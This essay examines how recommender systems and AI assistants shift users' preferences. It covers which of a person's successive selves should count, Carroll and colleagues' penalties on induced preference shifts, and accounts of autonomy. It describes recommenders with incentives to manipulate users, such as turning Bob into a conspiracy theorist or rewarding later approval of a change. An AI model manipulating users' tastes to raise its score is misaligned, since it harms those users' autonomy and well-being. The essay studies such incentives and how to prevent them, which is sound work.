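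If Benton is right, asking users what they want might reduce the problem without removing it. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and hostile, but it showed readers fewer tweets from the other side. People who rarely hear from their opponents have fewer chances to learn to trust them. Rawls gives no weight to desires that people can satisfy only by violating just arrangements, and he thinks a society should discourage them. The desire to see one's opponents insulted isn't always of this kind, since free speech protects a lot of insults. But if a feed full of insults would make people less willing to respect each other's rights, a Rawlsian could object to it even when every user likes it.

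This doesn't permit a platform to engineer better citizens in secret. Rawls says moral education should rely on reasons as far as people can understand them, and shouldn't take unfair advantage of human weakness. A feed that secretly used people's craving for approval to make them more tolerant would fail that condition.

### When people accept a feed because they grew up with it

Users may accept a feed's terms because the feed has accustomed them to those terms. A woman who has used one since she was eight may find constant notifications normal and see no reason to object. Contract theorists can reply that her acceptance doesn't show that the terms are justified. The people behind the veil of ignorance are idealised and don't know which feed they grew up with, if any. Similarly, the terms fail Scanlon's test if she could reasonably object to them, even if she has no wish to.

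But real people have to work out what the idealised people behind the veil would choose. Rawls says that anyone can do this at any time by keeping to arguments that the veil allows, and that it must make no difference who does it or when. Long-term users of feed A and feed B should therefore reach the same conclusions about which objectives are acceptable. This requires them to agree on what people need, even if their feeds have led them to value different things. They also need to know how feeds change people, because the people behind the veil are supposed to know the relevant general facts. If users of feed A believe that feeds hardly change people's tastes and users of feed B believe that feeds change them easily, the two groups may reach different conclusions even if both keep to arguments that the veil allows.

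Their sense of fairness also has to be reliable. Rawls adjusts his description of the original position until the resulting principles fit the moral judgements that people hold on reflection, a state he calls reflective equilibrium. If a feed has changed those judgements, it can influence the description and, through it, the principles. Rawls suggests that people who doubt their moral convictions because of how they acquired them can check whether the convictions match what they would choose in the original position. This helps only if the feed hasn't also changed their idea of what makes that position fair. They could compare their judgements with those of people who never used the feed, but this would miss any influence that affected everyone.

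Scanlon's test needs an account of which objections are reasonable. Suppose the woman with an eating disorder has come to love the dieting videos and has no complaint. She could still reasonably reject objective P if her health gives her a reason that her new liking doesn't cancel. That seems right, but it depends on a judgement about what is good for her, which is part of a theory of well-being and doesn't come from the agreement. The test does add a way to weigh her claim against other people's, so that 999 slightly better evenings can't outweigh it.

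## Which of a person's successive selves should count

Another approach relies on users' own preferences and asks whether to count those a user had before the feed changed her or those she has now. This treats her as a group whose members disagree and live one after another. Philosophers often call the members "selves", a usage that owes a lot to Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). A self is just the person as she is while a particular set of preferences lasts, so using the term doesn't require believing that she is literally several people.

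The problem comes up in the theory of prudence, which is about what people should do for their own good. According to Bricker's *Prudence* (1980), whether someone led a prudent life depends on her own concept of the good, but her concepts at different times may radically conflict.

The real-time objective, which adds up live engagement, lets each self score the moments it lives through. Carroll and colleagues also write down objectives that let one self score every step. In their changing-reward model, the person starts with way of scoring θ₀ and ends with θ_H:

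- Earlier self: U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … up to step H
- Final self: U = R_θ_H(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ_H(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … up to step H
- Privileged self: U = R_θ\*(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ\*(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … up to step H

Here θ\* is a way of scoring that the designer has singled out as the right one.

### The earlier self

When someone first joins a platform, its feed has not yet shaped their preferences, which is a good reason to trust those preferences. Scoring everything by these initial preferences also seems to remove the incentive to change the user, since new preferences can't alter the scores.

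People sometimes want this kind of authority over their own future. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a man, Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to donate 10% of his pension to effective charities. He would like that now, but he expects to prefer giving the money to his children once he retires. The agreement is binding, so signing it would let him overrule his retired self.

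But some earlier selves are not worth preserving. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, this objective favours keeping him that way. If something else changes his mind, the best policy by this objective is to change it back, regardless of what he now wants. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking him again every year may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will say he still wants conspiracy theories.

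Locking in someone's preferences can mean stopping her from doing what she wants. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that helps a woman in a cooking game. She cares about the score and likes delivering plates, but doing any task makes her enjoy it more. While crossing the kitchen, she sees that she could easily drop an onion into a pot, which would raise the score. If she does, she will start to enjoy onions and spend less time on plates. A robot that maximises her original preferences would therefore block her from reaching the pot.

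The earlier self may also want to change. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness in everything, but he wishes he valued it slightly less and frivolity slightly more. A feed that scored videos by his current preferences would keep showing him serious ones. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly score a move from one set of preferences to another, so their model can't properly represent a meta-preference like Giang's.

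An earlier self may not know enough to judge, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences, such as falling in love for the first time, that teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and can change their core preferences. The earlier self has to score falling in love without knowing what it is like.

### The self who looks back

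The final self has more experience, and people often refine their judgements over time. Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) gives the example of someone who logs on to social media meaning to stay for five minutes but stays for thirty, because logging on changes what they prefer. Their preference changes back when they log off, so asking them then would reveal a mistake that asking during the session would miss.

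This works because the influence wears off before the person judges it. If the influence lasts, the final objective rewards any change that leaves people approving of what happened to them. This makes converting Bob worthwhile even with a horizon of one step, and the same incentive arises when chat assistants are trained on ratings given after the event.

Later approval can be a bad guide even without manipulation. Deborah, another of Pettigrew's characters, has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child too much to swap them for any other, including the healthy child she could have had. Her later approval is no reason to conceive now, because she would presumably be just as attached to the other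 child if she waited.

*Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2021) also discusses how parents come to prefer having had the particular child they had. The paper adds that the selves before and after such a change may differ even in their higher-order preferences. Asking Deborah which preferences she wants to have might therefore produce the same disagreement.

### The writer who becomes a poet

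In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the earlier self and the final self both give bad guidance. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if being one wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

To compare the objectives, suppose the assistant works with Derek for five years. If it encourages him one year, he is a poet the next. If it stops, he gives up poetry and his old ambition returns. In Carroll and colleagues' example, the unhappy poet rates each step of poetry −10. Suppose also that ambitious Derek rates a year of poetry 10, and that both selves rate a year without poetry 0.

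| Assistant's policy | Earlier self scores every year | Each self scores its own years | Final self scores every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourage him | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage him every year | 40 | −40 | −40 |
| Encourage him every year except the last | 40 | −40 | 40 |

The earlier self's objective favours four years of poetry, even though Derek hates those years while he is living through them. Using this objective was supposed to remove the incentive to change him, but here the change comes with the outcome that his earlier self wants. In another case from Carroll and colleagues, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant therefore has to make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three.

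The last two rows of the table describe the same five years, with Derek a poet from the second year to the fifth. The final self's totals differ by 80 points only because, in the last row, the assistant lets him give up just before he judges the whole period. His ambition then returns, and he approves of his years as a poet. Carroll and colleagues list this as the best policy under the final objective, although it makes his judgement more favourable without improving any of the years he judges.

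Real-time scoring would leave Derek alone but convert Bob. The earlier self's objective protects Bob if he starts in his original state, but makes Derek miserable. One could argue that Derek should become a poet anyway, since he never expected it to make him happy. That argument would support valuing achievement above contentment, but it wouldn't show that earlier selves should always decide.

### An idealised self

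A designer who trusts neither a user's first self nor their last can choose a better one. This privileged self might be a state the person is sometimes in, such as rested and sober, or a self that nobody has ever been. In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows everything. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed considering what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished they were. Because the privileged self's preferences, θ\*, are fixed in advance, a feed can't improve its score by changing the standard.

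But the formula doesn't specify how to choose θ\*. The best policy is to encourage Derek to write if the designer privileges his ambitious self, and to leave him alone if the designer privileges the unhappy poet. If a streaming company decides that a user's "real" self is the one who likes long documentaries, it has already decided that documentaries are better for her than short clips. That may be true, but the company needs evidence other than her preferences, because she also has a self that prefers the clips.

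A company also can't interview an idealised self. Carroll and colleagues argue that researchers would have to infer its preferences from the biased and inconsistent feedback of real people, which would take a good model of those biases. They know of no convincing way to build one at the scale needed. Even a perfect estimate of θ\* doesn't guarantee that the user keeps the preferences it describes, as Derek's case shows when his ambitious self is privileged.

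Users of feed A and feed B might also want different things even if they knew more and had thought for longer. If the two groups would want the same things, the company would have a common standard for comparing the feeds. But Yudkowsky's version of this idealisation also depends on who people wish they were, and a year on a feed may have changed that.

### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew came to the problem when he was deciding whether to adopt a child. He values time with friends and expected that, as a parent, he might value time with the child more. He argues that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, and combine those values into one score for each option, rather than let a single self decide.

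For option x, write uᵢ(x) for self i's score and wᵢ for its weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The combined score is a weighted average:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Suppose a recommender can either leave a woman's tastes alone or change them. If it leaves them alone, both her earlier and her later self score the result at 6. If it changes them, her earlier self scores the result at 1 and her later self scores it at 9. Give the earlier self weight w and the later self weight 1 − w:

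keep her tastes: 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

change her tastes: 1w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 8w

Keeping her tastes scores 6, and changing them scores 9 − 8w, where w is the weight on her earlier self. Changing them therefore scores higher only if w is below 3/8. With equal weights it scores 5, and with a weight of 1/4 on the earlier self it scores 7.

Her preferences don't determine w, because her earlier self has a reason to favour any weight above 3/8 and her changed self has a reason to favour any weight below it. Averaging their answers would require another set of weights, and the two selves would disagree about those too.

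Half of Pettigrew's book is about how to set the weights. He discusses Parfit, who defended caring less about a future self if one is only weakly connected to it psychologically. This would offer some protection against a feed that transforms its users, because the more it changed the woman, the less her later self's 9 would count. But a feed could change her in 20 small steps, with each self closely connected to the next. Her later self could also give her earlier self less weight by the same argument.

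It is also unclear how much a person's past selves should count. In an example of Pettigrew's, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she no longer has any interest in music and is committed to studying physics. A feed that added up her preferences over all those years might keep showing her guitar lessons, which most people would find absurd. Pettigrew also asks whether a present self can owe something to past selves whose sacrifices it now benefits from. If so, past preferences would sometimes keep some weight after the person has lost them.

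As with the café staff, the threshold is right only if a point means the same before and after the change. If the woman's 9 after the change is worth only 5 on her old scale, no weight makes changing her tastes the better option.

### When the choice creates the judge

Weighing a person's successive selves is easier when the decision doesn't affect which selves will exist. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a high-octane theme park when he is ninety. He would love it today but probably won't at ninety. His tastes at that age don't depend on whether he pays, so he at least knows which selves' preferences to weigh.

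Aneri is choosing between joining the police and working as a conservation officer. She currently values conformity a little more than self-direction, and the conservation job would suit her. The police would give her much less freedom, but training with them would probably make her value conformity more, and she would then fit police work slightly better than she now fits conservation work. If she turns the police down, the more conformist Aneri will never exist. A recommender that influences taste makes choices like this for its users, often without their knowledge.

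The woman in the 3/8 example also has two possible later selves. The later self who gives 6 has her old tastes, and the one who gives 9 has new tastes. Only one of them will exist. Suppose the changed self would score keeping the old tastes at 2, while the unchanged later self agrees with the earlier self and would score the change at 1. Give the earlier self a weight of 1/4. If we count only the selves who exist under each option, changing her tastes wins by 7 to 6, as before. If we instead divide the remaining 3/4 equally between the two possible later selves, the totals are

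keep her tastes: 1/4 × 6 + 3/8 × 6 + 3/8 × 2 = 4.5

change her tastes: 1/4 × 1 + 3/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 9 = 4

and keeping them wins. The weight on the earlier self is the same in both calculations. The result depends on whether a self who will never exist gets a say.

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, argues that a choice between lives should depend on how you would feel about each life while leading it, and that your view of a life you aren't leading is irrelevant. Suppose you are deciding whether to marry, and you know that whichever you choose, you will wish you had done the opposite. If you would rate marriage at 4 when married, and single life at 6 when single, you should stay single, even though you will then wish you were married.

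This settles some cases without counting the views of people who never exist, but not the choice between feeds A and B, because users of each rate their own feed at 8. It may be sensible advice for someone planning her own life, but a platform that used it as an objective could have a reason to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he would then score his life much higher.

Letting preferences set the standard at all is also a problem when they depend on which life a person leads. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist warns of incoherence if preferences determine what is better for us and desires determine what is good for us. Suppose a woman would enjoy being married but would then prefer to be single, and would dislike single life if she had it. The desires she would have in each life would make marriage good for her and single life bad. But the preferences she would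 have if married would make single life better for her, so something bad for her would be better for her than something good.

### "As judged by themselves"

Lawyers and policymakers face a version of this problem when they try to help people without imposing outside values on them. One common test is whether an intervention makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein and Paul (2024), in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, explain that the test is appealing because it respects people's own judgements and may promote their welfare, since people are uniquely placed to know whether their choices make them better off.

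*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) argues that testing whether people are better off by their own judgement gives no unique answer for decisions involving transformative experiences, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose. If an intervention also shapes the judgement used to evaluate it, a favourable judgement doesn't show that the alternative would have been worse. Users of feed A and users of feed B can both truthfully report that their feed made them better off, and someone who had spent a year on each would prefer whichever she used last.

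The test still works in many cases. It can rule out an intervention that people reject both before and after it, or one that they approve of only while it is happening, as with the person who meant to log on for five minutes. Paul and Sunstein suggest that welfarist criteria, which compare how well people's lives go, may settle the remaining cases. They acknowledge serious questions about incommensurability, since two very different lives may not be comparable on a single scale. Still, if feed A left its users lonely and short of sleep and feed B didn't, a company could reasonably choose B without deciding which self was the real one.

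This is a good reply, but it requires officials and companies to decide what a good life is in the cases where an intervention changes people most. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, suggests that even then there may not be a single answer. She argues that the same adaptive preference, meaning one formed by adjusting to limited options, can be good for a person from one point in her life and bad for her from another. If so, a company could know everything about how a feed affects its users and still have to choose the point in their lives from which to judge it.

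## Limiting how far a system may change its users

If nobody can say which of a user's successive selves should set the standard, a designer could instead try to leave the user's tastes roughly as they would have been without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, defend this as a form of caution. Designers may not know which changes of taste are good, but they may be able to name a few that are unlikely to do much harm, and be suspicious of large departures from those.

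Ignoring changes in users' tastes isn't neutral, because an objective that counts only engagement gives every such change a value of zero. A system could replace everything a user cares about without lowering its score, provided she kept clicking. Restraint also requires less authority over users, since a company that has no right to decide what people should want can still try not to interfere with their tastes.

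### Predicting the shift before anyone sees the feed

Carroll and colleagues want companies to estimate how a new recommender would change its users before they deploy it. They describe a user's tastes at step t with a list of numbers, uₜ, and an item with another list, xₜ. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the item's value to her, written uₜ·xₜ. The company can't observe uₜ, but it has logs of what earlier recommenders offered her and what she picked. The method has four steps:

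1. Train a neural network on the logs to predict each user's next pick. The network must first output an estimate of her current tastes. A fixed formula then turns this into a prediction, on the assumption that she is more likely to pick items she values more. To predict well, the network has to learn how tastes change.
2. Simulate the new recommender. Starting from a real user's history, the network estimates her next tastes, the new recommender offers her some items, and the formula picks one. The offer and the pick join her history, and the cycle repeats. Many such runs show where her tastes might go.
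3. Choose some "safe shifts" for comparison. One candidate is no change at all, which Carroll and colleagues call very crude. Another is "natural preference shifts", meaning the way her tastes would develop if a recommender offered her items at random. Ideally they would use the tastes of someone who could look through everything and choose freely, and random offers are a stand-in for that.
4. Train the new recommender on the simulated users, with a penalty for departing from the safe shifts.

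The method depends heavily on the formula in the first step. If a man picks poker streams out of habit, the network's estimate will be that he likes them.

To measure a departure, write vₜ for the tastes the user would have had under a safe shift, and E for the average over simulated runs. The distance is

D = E[(u₁·x₁ − v₁·x₁) + (u₂·x₂ − v₂·x₂) + …]

where each x is an item she picks from the new recommender. An item worth 8 to her with the tastes the feed has given her, and 3 with the tastes she would otherwise have had, adds 5 to the distance. Only items she picks count. Suppose a feed never shows her any politics, she loses interest in it, and she watches cooking videos that she would have liked just as much anyway. The distance is zero, although she has lost a taste. Carroll and colleagues say that designers could easily substitute another measure.

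The penalised objective turns out to be familiar. If a designer subtracts a third of each of the two distances from engagement and multiplies the result by three, the score for an item is

uₜ·xₜ + u₀·xₜ + vₜ·xₜ

where u₀ is her initial tastes and vₜ is now her tastes under random offers. So three versions of the user score each item: the one she is, the one she was at the start, and the one she would have become. Carroll and colleagues weight them equally in their experiments and describe the mixture as hedging their bets. Someone still has to choose the weights, as with Pettigrew's collective of selves.

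### How the penalty did in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because nobody can check an estimate against a real person's actual tastes. They represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle, with everyone starting near 130°. Users whose tastes lay near 80° or 270° chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also tended to adopt tastes that suited what they expected to see. The researchers trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each.

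The table shows totals averaged over 1,000 histories for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. Engagement is how much users valued the items, given their tastes at the time.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
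| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users' tastes into one small region of the circle. What they ended up watching had almost no value when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Few companies would consider that drop of about 30% slight, though Carroll and colleagues describe it that way.

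A real company would have to train on the learned model of its users instead of on the users themselves, and this worked nearly as well. The long-horizon recommender's three scores added up to 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. Estimates from the learned model also put the two versions in the right order, but the estimate for the one without the penalty was 7.17, more than double the true figure. Overrating that version is a worrying error for a safety check. A likely reason is that a recommender that changes people a lot gives them preferences that the old logs don't cover.

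Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would have an incentive to manipulate its users, so these numbers don't measure how often real feeds manipulate people. They also expect real people's tastes to depend on beliefs about the world, which a model might need far more data to capture. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still described analyses with real human data as future work.

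### Scoring by the tastes she would have had

The 2024 paper also considers natural shifts on their own, without the user's current or initial tastes. With θ again standing for a way of scoring outcomes, the objective is

U = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | the system does nothing) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

At each step, every way of scoring that the person might have had by then counts in proportion to its probability. This improves on letting the earlier self decide because the standard can change. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist but would lose interest if left alone, the system shows him conspiracy content once and then stops.

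Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a similar idea in 2022, based on cause and effect. A recommendation today can raise a woman's clicks tomorrow by introducing her to a series with more episodes to watch or by changing her tastes. Their path-specific objectives credit the system only for effects that don't pass through a part of the world that designers have marked as delicate, here her tastes. Suppose a video adds two clicks tomorrow through the series and five through her changed tastes. An ordinary objective credits the system with all seven. A path-specific objective credits it with only two, because the designer calculates tomorrow's clicks as if her tastes had followed the baseline.

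The system then gains nothing by changing the user's tastes, but it may still change them as a side effect. Derek, the would-be poet, would go on wanting to write if the assistant left him alone, so he is no better off than under an objective based on what his earlier self wanted.

A stricter version forbids influence outright. The system maximises the real-time objective, but only over policies π for which

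P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀)

where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. This protects both Bob and Derek. But in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, it leaves doing nothing as the only optimal policy. Because θ includes beliefs, the constraint could even rule out a weather app, since a man who learns that it will rain changes his rating of a picnic.

### Keeping tastes where they are

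Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, make stability itself the objective. In their model, a user's tastes are an arrow pₜ of length 1, and each item is another such arrow, qₜ. The more closely the two arrows point the same way, the more she likes the item. Seeing it pulls her tastes towards it if she likes it and pushes them away if she doesn't:

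new tastes = pₜ + η(pₜ·qₜ)qₜ, rescaled to length 1

Here η measures how impressionable she is. A recommender can easily please such a user by repeatedly showing her anything she likes even slightly, until she comes to love it. Dean and Morgenstern therefore reward the system at each step with pₜ·p₀, which equals 1 when her tastes are the same as at the start.

Always showing her the item closest to her tastes doesn't achieve this. Suppose the closest item is a jazz track 20° away, and η is 0.1. After ten plays her tastes are only 8° from the track, and after fifty less than 1°. Other listeners who began near that track end up in the same place, a loss of variety that Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. They propose picking items at random, with probabilities that make the pulls cancel out. If a folk track lies 20° away on the other side, playing each track half the time keeps her tastes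 roughly in the middle.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that this works with high probability if people become less impressionable over time, the catalogue has suitable items around the user's tastes, and the system knows the user's initial tastes. The last condition is awkward because testing a user's reaction to a track changes her tastes. They show when her initial tastes can be recovered in principle, but leave a practical method for future work.

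A recommender optimising for stationarity wouldn't turn Derek into a poet, because the objective scores his tastes and not his career. But the objective gives the system no credit when he enjoys something. It also penalises changes the system didn't cause, so a recommender would score better by pulling a teenager back to the cartoons she was outgrowing.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran hold that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so they would limit its size. Write Δ(t) for the distance between the tastes a user is expected to have at step t with the system and those expected under the baseline. A policy is admissible only if

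Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

The total budget B is meant to limit how much the user changes, and the cap δ is meant to limit how fast, but neither formula quite does so. Δ(t) measures how far she is from the baseline, not how far she has moved since the last step, so a system may move her the whole distance δ in one step. Limiting the increase in Δ(t) from one step to the next would come closer to limiting how fast she changes.

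The sum also counts a lasting change again at every step. Suppose an app gives a woman a love of opera that puts her 2 points from the baseline, and the limit on the sum is 24 points with monthly steps. After a year the sum reaches the limit, and the app would have to rid her of her love of opera to stay within it.

Because Δ(t) is based on expected tastes, it can also miss large changes. If a feed is equally likely to turn a political moderate into an extremist of the left or of the right, his expected position is still in the middle and Δ(t) is zero. Comparing the whole range of outcomes, as the outright ban on influence requires, would detect the change.

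These faults look fixable. Choosing B and δ is harder, and Kanwal and Tran leave both open as decisions that are partly about values.

### A veto for every self

Another of Carroll and colleagues' proposals permits influence as long as none of the person's possible selves would rather the system did nothing. Write EU_θ(π) for the expected total of policy π when θ scores every step. The policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

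EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

Several policies may pass. The full rule, ParetoUD, picks one of them such that any switch to another passing policy that helps one self would hurt another.

The user's selves before and after a change each compare two outcomes on their own scale, so a point on one scale needn't equal a point on the other. If a woman would rather be left alone in both states, both of her selves veto influencing her, even where doing so would score higher on the real-time objective.

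In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction. Over three steps, his original self scores doing nothing at 30. A single exposure to conspiracy content reduces this to −100 + 10 + 10 = −80, and further exposures reduce it more. Converted Bob scores three steps of nothing at −300 and would welcome any exposure, but he cannot object because the rule lets selves veto only action. Diana's case has the same numbers, so the rule never lets her trainer nudge her off the couch.

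The rule doesn't determine which of feeds A and B to choose either. Each feed's users rate their own feed at 8 and the other at 3. Suppose newcomers rate both at 5. If everyone would rate having no feed at 2, both feeds pass and neither is better for every self. If everyone would rate having no feed at 4, both fail, because each feed's users would rather have no feed than the other one.

A self counts as reachable if any policy open to the system could produce it. A more persuasive system can therefore produce more selves, and each of them has a veto, even those the system would never create. This makes the rule strictest for the systems that could do the most harm, but Kanwal and Tran object that it would usually recommend inaction. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, and reply that if no action is unambiguously good, designers may need to ask whether to build the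 system at all.

### What would have happened otherwise

Most of these rules depend on what would have happened without the system, and a feed, unlike Bob's system, can't simply do nothing.

Random offers change people too. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, random offers moved users' tastes towards the region opposite the one the long-horizon recommender favoured. Dean and Morgenstern cite a 2019 proof by Jan Hązła and colleagues that, in a similar model where everyone sees the same randomly chosen content, the population almost surely splits into two opposed camps in the long run.

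In a chronological feed, an account that posts ten times a day gets ten times the space of one that posts once, so the most frequent posters do the most to shape users' tastes. The feed also reflects any influence that an engagement ranking has had on whom users follow.

The baseline could instead be what users would be like if the platform didn't exist, but they might then use a rival. Suppose the users of feed A would otherwise use feed B, and vice versa. A ban on departing from the baseline would then require each company to give its users the tastes that the other's feed produces.

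Any baseline also has to start from the tastes people have now. If ten years of short videos have left a man restless after thirty seconds of anything, a new feed that restored his patience would count as interfering with him. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline works for preventing manipulation but fails where people's present course involves harm such as addiction or discrimination. Carroll and colleagues point out that in education and therapy, changing people for the better may be the system's main purpose.

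Kanwal and Tran would vary the baseline with the context, and suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. This allows for growth, but it also makes the baseline an ideal. A company that has to keep its pupils close to how they would have turned out with a good tutor is following somebody's view of a good education rather than leaving them alone.

### Living with a rough baseline

Defenders of restraint can reply that a baseline doesn't have to be neutral to be useful. Carroll and colleagues treat a large departure from the safe shifts as a reason to investigate, and they expect to flag some harmless recommenders. A baseline can be rougher when it is used to trigger a review than when it is part of the system's objective. If a language app is flagged, someone can look at why the learners changed and approve the app. A company can also compare a new feed with several baselines,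 such as random offers, a chronological feed and the old ranking. If the new feed takes people far from where each of these would have left them, it hardly matters which baseline is the right one. But whoever investigates still needs a view about which changes are acceptable, and restraint was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Users could also limit the influence themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user whose opinion is a number between −1 and 1. Her next opinion is a mixture of her original opinion, her friends' opinions and, if she clicks on it, the recommendation. Whenever her opinion has drifted from the original by more than she will tolerate, she cuts her probability of clicking, for example from 80% to 40% and then to 20%.

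Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her original opinion, this probability falls to zero, and the recommender eventually stops affecting her directly. It can still affect her indirectly through friends who keep clicking. She also loses whatever she enjoyed about the content, so the strategy is worthwhile only if she cares enough about keeping her opinion.

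In this scheme users set their own limits, so someone who wants to learn to love opera could set hers high. But in the model, the user always knows exactly what she used to think, and her original opinion keeps pulling her back. A real person whose new opinion feels like one she has always held would see no reason to click less.

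## Judging how a preference was changed

When a recommender's users have changed a lot, anyone reviewing it needs a way to tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. One approach is to judge how a change came about rather than what people ended up wanting. Suppose Ines and Theo use the same music app and have both come to love jazz over the past year. Ines was curious about it, looked up albums, skipped what bored her and took a break in the spring. Theo never asked for jazz. The app played it after every album he chose, he got tired of skipping it, and eventually he started to like it. They now have the same tastes and are equally satisfied, but many people would say that something went wrong only in Theo's case.

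Suppose users of feed A formed their tastes as Ines did, and users of feed B formed theirs as Theo did. A company would then have a reason to choose A without deciding whose tastes are better. If both groups formed their tastes as Ines did, judging how the tastes were formed can't rank the feeds.

### Sour grapes

Social choice theory normally assumes that people's preferences don't depend on which options are available. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) objects to this with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he won't get them, so his preferences can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. A recommender can produce them by leaving things out. If a music app stops offering folk and its listeners lose interest, a survey in which nobody misses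 folk doesn't justify dropping it.

Elster judges whether a preference is autonomous by how it arose, and whether it is moral by its content. Conformity can give someone an admirable desire that isn't autonomous, and he sees no way to rule out that a spiteful desire could be autonomous. He admits that he can't define autonomy positively, so he lists processes that undermine it, such as adapting one's desires to what is possible, what other people do, or what one has done in the past. This list explains the worry about Theo, but a company that applied it strictly could satisfy few preferences, because most people's taste in music is partly shaped by their friends and habits.

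Elster also considers the reply that any institution for weeding out bad preferences would end up serving people who want power. He answers that public discussion can change preferences through reasons, without censorship. But he warns that people who adjust their views merely to match what they have said in public haven't become more autonomous.

### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons are distinctive because they have desires about which of their desires should move them to act. He compared two drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want that desire to move him to act, while the willing addict is glad to have the desire. They may behave the same way, but only the unwilling addict is moved by a desire he doesn't identify with.

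Frankfurt's account describes a person's desires at one time and leaves out how he got them. If Theo is now glad to love jazz, he resembles the willing addict. Frankfurt accepted this consequence, and held that how someone came to identify with a desire doesn't affect whether he acts freely.

Historical accounts of autonomy disagree because they also consider how a desire was formed. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman proposed, roughly, that a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention to it. Their ability to reflect must also not have been impaired, and they must not be deceiving themselves. Ines easily meets these conditions, but Theo meets them only if he would have gone along with the app's playlists had he seen how they were changing him.

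A platform could approximate this test by showing Theo a year of his listening history and asking whether he objects to it. But he would answer as someone who loves jazz, and might be grateful. Christman's condition about impaired reflection should exclude answers from people whose judgement the process has damaged, but it wouldn't exclude Theo's, because being fond of jazz doesn't damage his judgement.

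### Legitimate and illegitimate change

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (Ammann, 2023) applies this kind of thinking to AI systems. The argument has three premises: people's values are malleable, some changes of value are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change. Ammann concludes that designers must avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

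The evidence for the first premise is that people's values change over their lives, often because those values started out uncertain or unfinished, and that people aspire to values they don't yet have. For the second premise, Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. Changing a person's values also changes the standard they would use to judge the result, so it is clearer to judge the procedure.

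In Ammann's examples, Daniel finds jazz dull but suspects he is missing something, and spends weeks listening attentively until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Daniel had far more control over his change than Elsa had over hers, and he could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. Ammann treats this self-determination as a matter of degree. A third person, Finley, comes to love jazz because a recommender shows them many videos about it. Finley had no prior wish to love jazz, and the company's interests shaped the recommendations, but nobody coerced Finley. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Most changes that real feeds cause are probably closer to Finley's case than to the other two.

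The third premise needs little defence, since a feed affects what people see and therefore what they have to reflect on.

Ammann argues that blocking legitimate change is also a harm. A society that arbitrarily kept people from pursuits that might change them would deny them a say in how their own lives develop. Anyone who wants that freedom has a reason to grant it to others. People have also often been wrong about what is valuable, which is a reason to let them change their minds.

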